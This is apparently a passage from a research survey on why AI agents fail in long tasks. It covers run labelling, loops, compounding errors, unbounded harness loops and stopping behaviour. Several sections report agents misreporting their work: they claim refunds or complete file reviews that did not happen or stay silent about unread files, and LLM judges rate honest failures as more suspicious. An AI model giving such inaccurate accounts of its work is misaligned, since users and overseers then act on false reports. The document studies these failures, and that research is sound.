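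Some researchers label runs from numbers alone, without reading the records. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, limits each run to 50 steps. A failed run that reaches the limit is labelled "budget exhausted". One that ends sooner is a "premature stop" if its score is at least 0.67 and "gave up" if it is lower. In one premature stop, GPT-5.4 found the right fare for a ride but never pressed the final button to request it. In a run labelled "gave up", Claude Opus stopped working on a planning task after 44 steps with a score of 0.65. If the score had been 0.02 higher, the same decision to stop would have been labelled a premature stop.

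When runs of the strongest models reached the limit, the benchmark's designers did not try to separate loops from real work on the task. A rule that flags three nearly identical actions in a row also flags ordinary scrolling, and they judged that a human reader is needed to tell the two apart reliably. The rule did work for a Qwen model whose loops were extreme, flagging 60 of that model's 119 failures in one version of the test.

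### Claims of success that the database contradicts

None of these labels depends on what the agent told the user. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what agents said with the recorded outcome in 9,876 customer-service conversations with simulated customers. The conversations come from tau2-bench, which checks the final state of the company's database. An agent might write that a $686 refund is on its way to the customer's card when the database contains no refund. Advani calls this "false success".

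The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. Advani searched the closing messages for phrases that announce success, such as "all set", and for phrases that admit failure or pass the customer to a human. This method labeled 36% of the failures as false successes and 44% as honest. The rest had phrases of both kinds or neither. Human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The share of failures that were false successes depended heavily on the setting:

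| Domain | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47–48% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, and the customer has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has a device to inspect. If the agent says that mobile data works again, the customer can check the phone and reply that it doesn't. The agent then gets a correction while it can still act on it, much as it does when a harness rejects a completion claim.

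This explanation is plausible, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study and had just 15 false successes. It may also differ from the other domains in many ways besides the customer's ability to check.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found that the model argued that the requested action should have worked but didn't query the database, the only way to find out whether it had.

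Advani repeated the study with records from AppWorld, in which agents write programs that use simulated shopping, music and payment apps. At the end of a run, the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani did not need to interpret the agent's wording. Among failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8%.

This higher figure comes from much narrower data. The models were all older ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. The analysis also leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. If all of those were counted as failures without a false claim, the share of failed runs that reported success would fall from 75.8% to about 29%. The published figure is therefore the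 chance that a failed agent reports success if it reports a result, not the chance that a failed agent misleads its user.

Among failed runs with a recorded status, agents falsely recorded success in 88% of those on the easiest tasks and 70% of those on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that recorded failure. They may have explored less. The falsely successful runs also tended to contain many commands that read data and few that changed it, although a task such as placing an order requires changing data.

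### Why a model that reads the record can miss the failure

Advani tested whether another language model could catch such cases by reading the conversation and judging whether the agent completed the task. The test used five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with five different prompts. Each judge's score was the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, and giving some of them the full task specification did not change that.

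The judges appear to rely on the agent's tone. They rated conversations with confident closing language as more complete, whatever the outcome. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the same measure fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. Every conversation in that comparison was a failure, so a judge that recognised them all would score about 0.5. The lower scores mean that the judges rated honest agents as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success. If a developer used such judges to reward agents, the agents could learn that admitting a failure lowers their reward.

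The corresponding result for AppWorld, where the best judge scored only 0.54, doesn't show that the judges missed the failures. All 200 runs in that test had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report of failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, between 0.27 and 0.37, do suggest the same bias against honest failure as in the customer-service records.

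Simple statistical classifiers did much better. One that counts words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. It had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same domains. Classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached only about 0.7, so they probably learned how false successes are worded in one kind of business. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may miss fewer false successes.

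### Files that the agent never opened

An agent's report of its work can be true or false whether or not the end result is correct. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked the accuracy of such reports directly. They asked agents to review a collection of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. The record of tool calls then showed which files the agent had seen.

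The test, OverclaimBench, has five such reviews. The files fit within each model's context window, the tools work, and the prompts apply no pressure. A file counts as read if the agent has seen even one line that appears nowhere else. Even so, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs by 12 models.

Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, which gives a total of 80.4%. The rest admitted that the review was partial. The mixture varied between models, as these five show, with 100 runs each:

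| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok 4.6 seldom said that it had read everything, but in 54 runs it didn't mention the files it hadn't opened. Counting only explicit false statements would make it look like the most honest of the 12 models. Claude Opus 5 always said whether it had read everything, and it was wrong more often than not.

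Skipping some files may be reasonable, since an experienced reviewer looks for likely trouble and doesn't read every line. Smyth and colleagues allow for this by not requiring agents to read any file in full. To test whether the gaps mattered, they planted defects in the files beforehand. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The difference comes mostly from what the agents read. They reported a defect 83% of the time when they had viewed all the relevant lines, and 2% of the time otherwise.

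Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects (77%). Their reports were less useful as reviews but safer to act on, because the user knew there was more to check.

In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents. With delegation, more runs covered every file, but the reports were no more honest. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. The main agent combines its subagents' summaries, which may not show what was skipped, so it could more easily make a false claim by accident.

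The rates apply to demanding reviews and probably not to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues developed their scenarios mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and used large collections with nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five reviews on security grounds, so its results come from the other two.

Developers' system cards, the safety documents published with new models, now cover misleading reports by the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The company's card for GPT-5.6, as Smyth and colleagues note, listed "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding. Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims".

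### Comparing the rates, and guessing at motives

The 45% and 80% figures are shares of different things, so they don't show how often agents mislead their users in each job. The customer-service agents failed in only 18% of conversations and so had few opportunities to claim a false success. Across all runs, explicit false claims occurred in about 6% of the customer-service conversations and 36% of the file reviews. The studies also define false claims differently, since Advani compares the agent's words with the result, while Smyth and colleagues compare them with the agent's own actions.

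A harness that tests an agent's claim to be finished turns early stops into longer runs, so one benchmark can have a lower rate of early stops than another entirely because of its harness.

A reader also cannot tell from a record why an agent made a false claim. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about training. One is that graders saw mainly the final report and preferred reports that sounded complete, so the model received less reward when it admitted a gap. The other is that the training tasks were easy enough for the model to do everything it reported. The model would then have been rewarded for finishing the work and for saying so at the same time, and the two would have diverged only when the work became tedious. The transcripts fit either explanation, and Smyth and colleagues did not run the training experiments that could distinguish between them.

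Their definition of overclaiming deliberately requires no judgement about intent, which is sensible because intent may not be visible in the record. In the log script example, the record of the agent that stopped too soon contains a passing test and a sentence saying that every log now works. Both would be there whether the agent had forgotten the compressed files or had remembered them and decided to stop anyway.

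## Experiments and code analysis: why some runs repeat themselves or never end

The record of a run can show that an agent typed the same installation command thirty times, but not why. Experiments can help explain the repetition because researchers can change one feature of a run, such as its length or the errors in its history, and measure the effect.

In the run with the installation command, the model repeated the command and the harness ended the run at the turn cap. These two events need separate explanations. Experiments on models help explain the repetition, while analysis of agents' source code can find harnesses that lack an effective cap.

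### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to estimate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to *s*. If the accuracy per step is *p*, the length is

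*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. An improvement that would barely show on a test of single steps therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real runs can break all three assumptions, and the effects go in different directions. In these invented cases, the agent makes an error on 1% of first steps:

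| What happens over 100 steps | Share of runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Every step has the same independent 1% risk | 37% |
| The risk rises steadily from 1% to 3% | 13% |
| Half the tasks carry no risk and half carry 2% per step | 57% |
| The risk stays at 1%, but the agent repairs 90% of its errors | 90% |

When errors cluster in the harder tasks, more runs are error-free, so more runs succeed than the formula predicts. Repair makes the largest difference, and agents in a sandbox can often fix their own errors. For example, an agent that breaks the log script can rerun the test, read the error message and undo the edit.

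### Lengthening a task without making it harder

Long tasks usually demand more planning and knowledge than short ones, which makes it hard to tell whether length itself causes failures. To isolate the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning and gave the model the knowledge it needed, a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

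Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, that would mean getting at most about 95.5% of turns right. The first turn is also slightly easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number.

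To study later turns, they scored each turn separately, based on whether the model correctly updated its own previous total. If the total should be 40 but the model has 38, and the next number is 5, then 43 counts as correct. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the history and the errors in it.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes by writing the history themselves. They filled in the model's earlier answers, with a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a flawless history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length did some harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. The models they tested with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a flawless history but still got worse after a flawed one.

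They call this "self-conditioning". Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs were free of errors, because it can only begin after a run's first error, when the run no longer counts as error-free. The effect matters more for agents, which can often recover from a mistake. If an early error makes later ones more likely, an agent may need several attempts at a fix that should have taken one.

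Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have led these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The setup also deleted the reasoning from previous turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. An agent repairing software can't disregard its earlier work as easily, because its edits are still in the files.

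Telling a model to check its previous total worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped. This method suits a running total because the model needs only the last total and the next word, whereas an agent also needs its original instructions.

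There are signs of a similar pattern in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that agents repeated mistakes in 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These estimates don't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

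### Longer tasks in realistic settings

For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON that lengthens more realistic tasks in controlled stages. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so a simple task counts as short even if an agent spends 50 steps on it. For operating-system and database tasks, they add required steps, such as a permission check or another filter. For websites and simulated robots, they join several separate tasks into one.

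The study covers more than 700 tasks and 3,100 runs, with models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. As tasks got longer, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks. Robot tasks became much harder with almost any extension.

If errors were independent and equally likely at every stage, each added stage would multiply the chance of success by the same fraction, so the success rate would fall by the most percentage points at first and by fewer later. A plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that the later stages are riskier than the earlier ones. That may be partly because of how HORIZON extends its tasks. Adding nested goals and conditions makes a task harder to plan as well as longer, so difficulty is less constant than in the running-total experiment.

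Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort failures into seven types: missed changes in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and memory limits. In one case of a forgotten constraint, an agent filtered a shop for new items and, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the basket. In a case of accumulated errors, an agent kept clicking on the same thing after the first click had failed. The model's labels agreed well with a human's on 40 failed runs, though two humans agreed with each other less well than that.

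Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but they break failures down by domain rather than by task length, which doesn't establish that shift. They recommend better memory, among other things. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), another large study, tested a simple version of this by giving ten open models a notepad that stayed in view throughout the run. On the longer tasks, the notepad improved no model's score and lowered the scores of six. Writing and rereading notes also uses up steps and context.

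Khanal and colleagues grouped 396 tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. They argue that success declines faster than it would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B, for example, solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group take about four times as many steps, it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it solved only 22%.

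That model is an exception, though. Eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to solve about 74% of the 30-to-120-minute tasks and solved 85%. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, since some document tasks that take a person most of an hour required only four to eight tool calls.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to correlated errors, because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. But correlation alone makes the number of flawless runs decline more slowly, as the invented case with two kinds of task shows. The decline would be faster only if the risk of a first error rose during the run or the agent became worse at recovering.

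*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) finds that a constant reliability per step fits the results of multistep workflows well. Reliability rises with model size but levels off below 100%. Mittal projects a 24% success rate for 100-step production work, equivalent to about 98.6% reliability per step. The studies use different tasks and models, and there may be no single curve that describes how agents' failure rates change with task length.

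### What the "meltdown onset point" detects

Khanal and colleagues also propose a way to find the moment when a run becomes incoherent. They look at the last five tool calls and calculate the share *pᵢ* that went to each tool. The variety in those calls is measured by their entropy,

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

The entropy is 0 if all five calls use the same tool and about 2.32 bits if each uses a different one. The meltdown onset point is the first step *t* at which *H*(*t*) exceeds a threshold *θ* and has risen by more than *δ* since step *t* − 5. Khanal and colleagues used 1,590 runs on short tasks to set *θ* at 1.711 bits and *δ* at 0.

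With these settings, an agent counts as being in meltdown whenever it uses at least four different tools in five calls and its calls have become more varied than they were five steps earlier. This is because five calls spread over three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, while five calls spread over four tools have 1.92. An agent that lists a folder, reads a script, edits it and runs a test could meet this definition while working sensibly.

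The agent with the failing installation command would never meet that condition, because repeating one tool gives an entropy of 0 and alternating between two gives less than 1 bit. The study's harness also stopped any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, which ended many such loops early.

This casts doubt on one of the study's more surprising results, that DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest scores on the longest tasks and also the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes get out of control. A simpler explanation may be that strong models use more kinds of tools. The thresholds were meant to match human judgements of which runs had melted down, but the reported calibration used ordinary short runs, so it can't show that the flagged runs were incoherent.

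### Why a model repeats itself

Experiments on the text that models write while reasoning explain repetition more directly. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. They varied the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

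Every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses at temperature zero, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. The small model also looped far more on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13%). In one case, the researchers had QwQ-32B continue the small model's text from just before a loop began, also at temperature zero. QwQ-32B made progress, so the text alone did not force the loop.

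One proposed explanation is that a model loops when the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step that goes back is easy. Suppose that in the training text, the writer moves forward 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. There are five possible ways forward, but only one suits each problem, and the model can't tell which. It therefore learns to give each way forward a probability of 14% (70%/5), while starting over keeps its 30%. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely option, so it starts over every time, even though the writer usually moved forward.

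Pipis and colleagues produced this effect in a small network trained on a kind of maze, in which five paths lead from a junction and one ends at the goal. At temperature zero, the network kept returning from the junction to the start. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

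A second experiment produced loops without any hard choice. This time the training examples showed the five paths being tried at random, so the network only had to learn to choose each with equal probability. Its estimated probabilities were slightly uneven, in the same way each time it returned to the junction. At temperature zero, these small differences sent it down the same wrong path repeatedly, and it reached the goal in 44% of attempts. With some randomness, it succeeded about 99% of the time. Training on examples that favoured untried paths removed the repetition even at temperature zero.

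Loops also strengthen themselves, because as a model repeats a passage, it assigns a higher probability to continuing it. In the maze, adding looping examples to just 0.1% of the training data pushed the probability of another return to the start towards 100% once a loop had begun.

A higher temperature makes it easier to leave a loop but doesn't teach the model which step was right. In a version of the first maze whose training examples included some exploration of wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 still needed an average of 67 moves where a perfect learner would have needed 25. (These results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained their networks after a reader found a fault in the code.)

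None of these experiments involved tools, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork. Retrying an installation with a different option is easy and familiar, while realising that Python's standard library can already read compressed files requires a specific insight. Each failure also adds another copy of the command to the history. Agents may repeat whole strategies in a similar way. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark whose heaviest tasks average more than 400 tool calls, reports that agents hold on to early assumptions and try only a narrow range of approaches.

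### Two vending-machine businesses that failed

Some derailed runs involve both a mistaken belief and a harness that keeps the run going. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sends a helper to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest average net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But in its shortest run it sold nothing. On the morning of a supplier's delivery date, the agent sent its helper to stock the machine. The goods were due later that day, so the helper reported an error, which the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours.

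The agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the agent reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. The harness answered each message that lacked a tool call with an instruction to continue the mission. At message 391 the agent wrote what it called its final response, but these automatic replies kept the run going until message 1,076. The agent did no useful work in those almost 700 extra messages, and by the end its replies were empty.

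The worst run by o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery. Later the model started writing that it was using a tool without calling it. The harness replied each time with the same reminder, and the model made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. The growing number of identical exchanges may have made the loop harder to leave, as in the maze, though Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

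A full memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. The harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its history reached that limit. Across nine models, there was little relation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped. A derailed run can also recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, wrote hundreds of messages complaining about its existence, then reread a delivery email and began selling again.

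All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the runs are better evidence of how an agent can derail than of how often current agents do. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which extends the test to a full simulated year.

### Loops that the software does not limit

The vending-machine runs at least had a cap of 2,000 messages. Some agent software has no such cap, or has one in the wrong place. This invented program lets an agent work on the log script until a reviewer, which is another language model, approves the result:

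```
while not approved:
    for turn in range(20):
        reply = agent_turn(history)
        if reply.finished:
            break
    approved, comments = review(reply)
    history.append(comments)
```

The inner loop allows the agent at most 20 turns, but the count returns to zero whenever the reviewer rejects the work and the outer loop starts again. After 50 rejections the agent may have taken 1,000 turns, with a longer history to process each time. The program will run forever if the reviewer never approves. A counter that starts before the outer loop and counts the turns in every attempt would limit the whole cycle.

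IAL-Scan, the program with which Hou and colleagues found their 47 faulty projects, looks for this kind of mistake by reading the source code without running it. It works in several steps:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and exits. This is necessary because the eight agent frameworks it covers express the same things differently, and a cycle may exist only in a framework's settings, with no visible loop in the code.
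2. It draws these parts as a graph and finds groups in which every part can lead back to every other. It keeps a group if the agent can reach it and if each pass makes a costly call or adds to a stored history.
3. It identifies what decides whether the cycle continues. This may be an ordinary counter, but it may also be the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce that output.

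In the invented program, the reviewer controls the outer cycle and the limit of 20 applies only to the inner one, so the scan should report it.

The code in the open-source project Bisheng keeps calling a model as long as the model's replies end with a request for a tool. If the request is for a web search, the code adds it to the history and calls the model again. If it is for any other tool, a `break` ends the inner loop that goes through the requests, but the outer loop continues. When that request comes first in the reply, the model receives the same history as before. Whether the program ever stops depends on whether the model eventually answers differently.

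IAL-Scan found 340 suspicious cycles across 6,549 projects. A language model then removed those that appeared harmless, leaving 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by reading the code.

| Pattern | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents with no limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier stage | 9 |
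| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
| Delegation to other agents or review by them | 5 |

An assistant published by NVIDIA contained one of the repeated-call faults. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a real one and tried again, with no limit on retries. Such code works well until a model gets stuck returning empty answers, and then it keeps calling the model without end.

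The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but that isn't an estimate of how common the fault is. The sample included only Python projects that used one of the eight frameworks and had at least one star on GitHub. The scan also missed at least seven faults, which Hou and colleagues found by checking alerts from two other methods. They applied those methods only to the 264 projects where the scan had already found something suspicious. Results also vary between runs of the step that uses a language model, and two repeat runs kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults.

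Code that could run forever may still never do so in practice. The model may always finish after a few turns, or the company running the program may set a time limit from outside the code. Hou and colleagues examined what the code permits and did not measure how often it had run out of control.

Their scan also deliberately leaves out agents that make no progress within a working limit, because a command's usefulness can't be judged from the source code. A harness with a cap of 240 turns would pass the scan even if the agent spent all 240 retrying the same failed installation.

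## Replays of graded runs: which signs show that an approach is working

Scoring an agent's work at several points in a run can show whether its commands are making progress, which source code can't show. Zheng and colleagues, whose theory of headroom was discussed earlier, collected about 1,400 runs with a full series of scores and asked what a harness should check when a run stalls or the agent quits.

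### Testing a rule on runs that are already over

Their first source is AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent starts with a program that works but performs badly, and tries to improve it. For tasks about speed, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, define the score as

*s* = ½ × log(*a*/*m*) / log(*a*/*b*),

where *a* is the running time of the original program, *b* that of an expert's version and *m* that of the agent's. They cap the result at 0 and 1. The original program scores 0 and the expert's scores 0.5. In one task the original took about 750 milliseconds and the expert's version 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got down to 18 milliseconds, which is worth about 0.93. Every halving of the running time adds 0.17 on this task until the score reaches the cap, so there is no obvious point at which the work is finished.

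Researchers can test a stopping rule on a stored series of scores without running an agent again. Suppose a run on a two-hour task scores 40 points out of 100 after 20 minutes and 55 after 50 minutes, and the agent quits after an hour. If a rule had ended every run at 30 minutes, this one would have finished with 40. Zheng and colleagues replay a restart by taking another recorded run of the same model on the same task. If that run reached 70 within its first hour, a harness that started afresh when the agent quit would have ended with 70 instead of 55. The method suits these benchmarks because they score an agent on the best version it submits, not the last.

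The AutoLab data cover 756 runs, with seven models each doing three runs per task. Zheng and colleagues removed 91 that had technical faults or incomplete scores, leaving 665. The agents saved their work as they went, and the researchers ran the verifier on each saved version. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, describe what seems to be the same set of runs, made in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Their only change to the tasks was to tell the agent to save a version after each iteration and keep a journal.

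The second source is FrontierSWE, a public benchmark of 34 software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. It has 1,517 runs by nine models, but only 724 show every grade, and the FrontierSWE results below are mostly based on those. They are spread unevenly across the models, with 131 of the 165 runs by Claude Fable 5.1 but only 11 of the 167 by a DeepSeek model. None of those 11 has more than one submission.

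Zheng and colleagues compare each run only with its siblings, meaning runs of the same model on the same task, at the same point in the budget to within 2.5%. Comparing all the runs would be misleading, because a stalled run is more likely to come from a weak model or a hard task and is often late in its budget, when improvements are rare anyway. Comparing siblings also lets them measure the effect of headroom without knowing the right reference score. Siblings share the same reference, so a run that is 10 points behind its sibling has 10 points more headroom.

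### How the runs ended

Agents ended 65.6% of the AutoLab runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53% of it. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but nearly all the early endings came shortly after a submission, so the agents had probably handed in their work and stopped.

The AutoLab models differed a great deal in how long they kept going:

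| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Rank by gain per hour allotted | Rank by gain per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |

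The last two columns leave out the first 5% of the budget. Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained the least relative to the time they were given, but the most relative to the time they used. Early work is usually the most productive, so a model that stops early will look efficient. This only partly explains the result, because Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going.

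Early endings also partly explain why a benchmark's average score flattens over time, since the score of a stopped run can no longer rise. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the flattening on AutoLab to this. The rest comes from slower progress in the runs that continued.

When an AutoLab agent stopped by itself, it claimed completion in its last message in 86.7% of cases. It mentioned the time in only 3.4% of these messages, and it checked a clock in only 10.1% of runs. In about a quarter of the messages, it claimed that the program was as good as it could get or that further work would gain little. These claims were somewhat informative, since a sibling run later overtook 24% of the runs with such claims, compared with 46% of runs with other completion claims.

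About 11% of the stops were probably accidental. The agent announced its next step but didn't take it, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Sibling runs overtook two-thirds of these runs. UK AISI's "submit" tool is meant to catch such mistakes.

Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved the score. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs. On FrontierSWE, the figures were 30% and 44%. A run's score relative to its sibling runs had no detectable effect on whether the agent stopped.

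The submission may not cause the stop, since an agent that has already decided to finish will save its work first. About a fifth of the versions saved on AutoLab had descriptions that suggested wrapping up, and the agent stopped soon after 31% of those, compared with 5% of the others. Either way, having little left to gain doesn't seem to be why the agents stopped.

To estimate what the stopped runs might have missed, Zheng and colleagues looked at siblings that were still working and within 5 points of the stopped run when it stopped. By the deadline, those siblings had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 on FrontierSWE (4.6 to 9.3). The AutoLab estimate stayed positive when the siblings also had to match on recent gains and time since the last improvement. But they couldn't match runs on the ideas the agent had left to try. The siblings may have kept going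 because they had untested ideas that the stopped agents lacked, so these figures may overstate what a stopped agent would have gained.

### A stall affects when, and headroom affects how much

In one AutoLab task, two runs by GLM-5.2 had each gone about 10% of the budget without a new best score, one at 65 points and the other at 91. The run at 65 later gained 22.7 points, and the run at 91 gained 1.0. A rule based only on the length of the stall would have treated them alike.

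The same pattern appears in the averages. Each row below shows the effect of one difference between siblings, with 95% intervals:

| Difference between siblings | What it changes | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled for twice as long | Odds of a new best in the next step | × 0.92 (0.85 to 1.01) | × 0.74 (0.66 to 0.86) |
| Stalled for twice as long | Size of the next improvement | +0.6 points (−0.7 to 2.1) | +0.3 points (−0.4 to 1.1) |
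| 10 points further behind | Size of the next improvement | +6.5 points (5.0 to 7.7) | +8.7 points (7.7 to 9.5) |
| 10 points further behind | Gain over the next tenth of the budget | +2.4 points (1.6 to 3.5) | +3.0 points (2.3 to 3.9) |

A stalled run is less likely to improve soon. The effect is clear on FrontierSWE but weak on AutoLab. Stalling has no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement, but headroom has a large one, because a new best score tends to land near the level that sibling runs reach. If most of a model's runs end at about 70, a run at 40 that finds the better approach will gain about 30 points, while one at 65 will gain about 5.

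The headroom effect is smaller among runs that already have a reasonable score. Many runs start at zero and make a big jump when their first working version appears, which raises the average. Among runs between 5 points and the 75th percentile of other models' final scores, those 10 points further behind gained about 1.5 points more on AutoLab (0.7 to 2.7) and 1.4 more on FrontierSWE (0.4 to 3.9) over the next tenth of the budget. This extra gain is still about half of the average gain for such runs. But at that rate, a run 10 points behind its sibling would remain nearly 5 points behind after spending another half of the budget.

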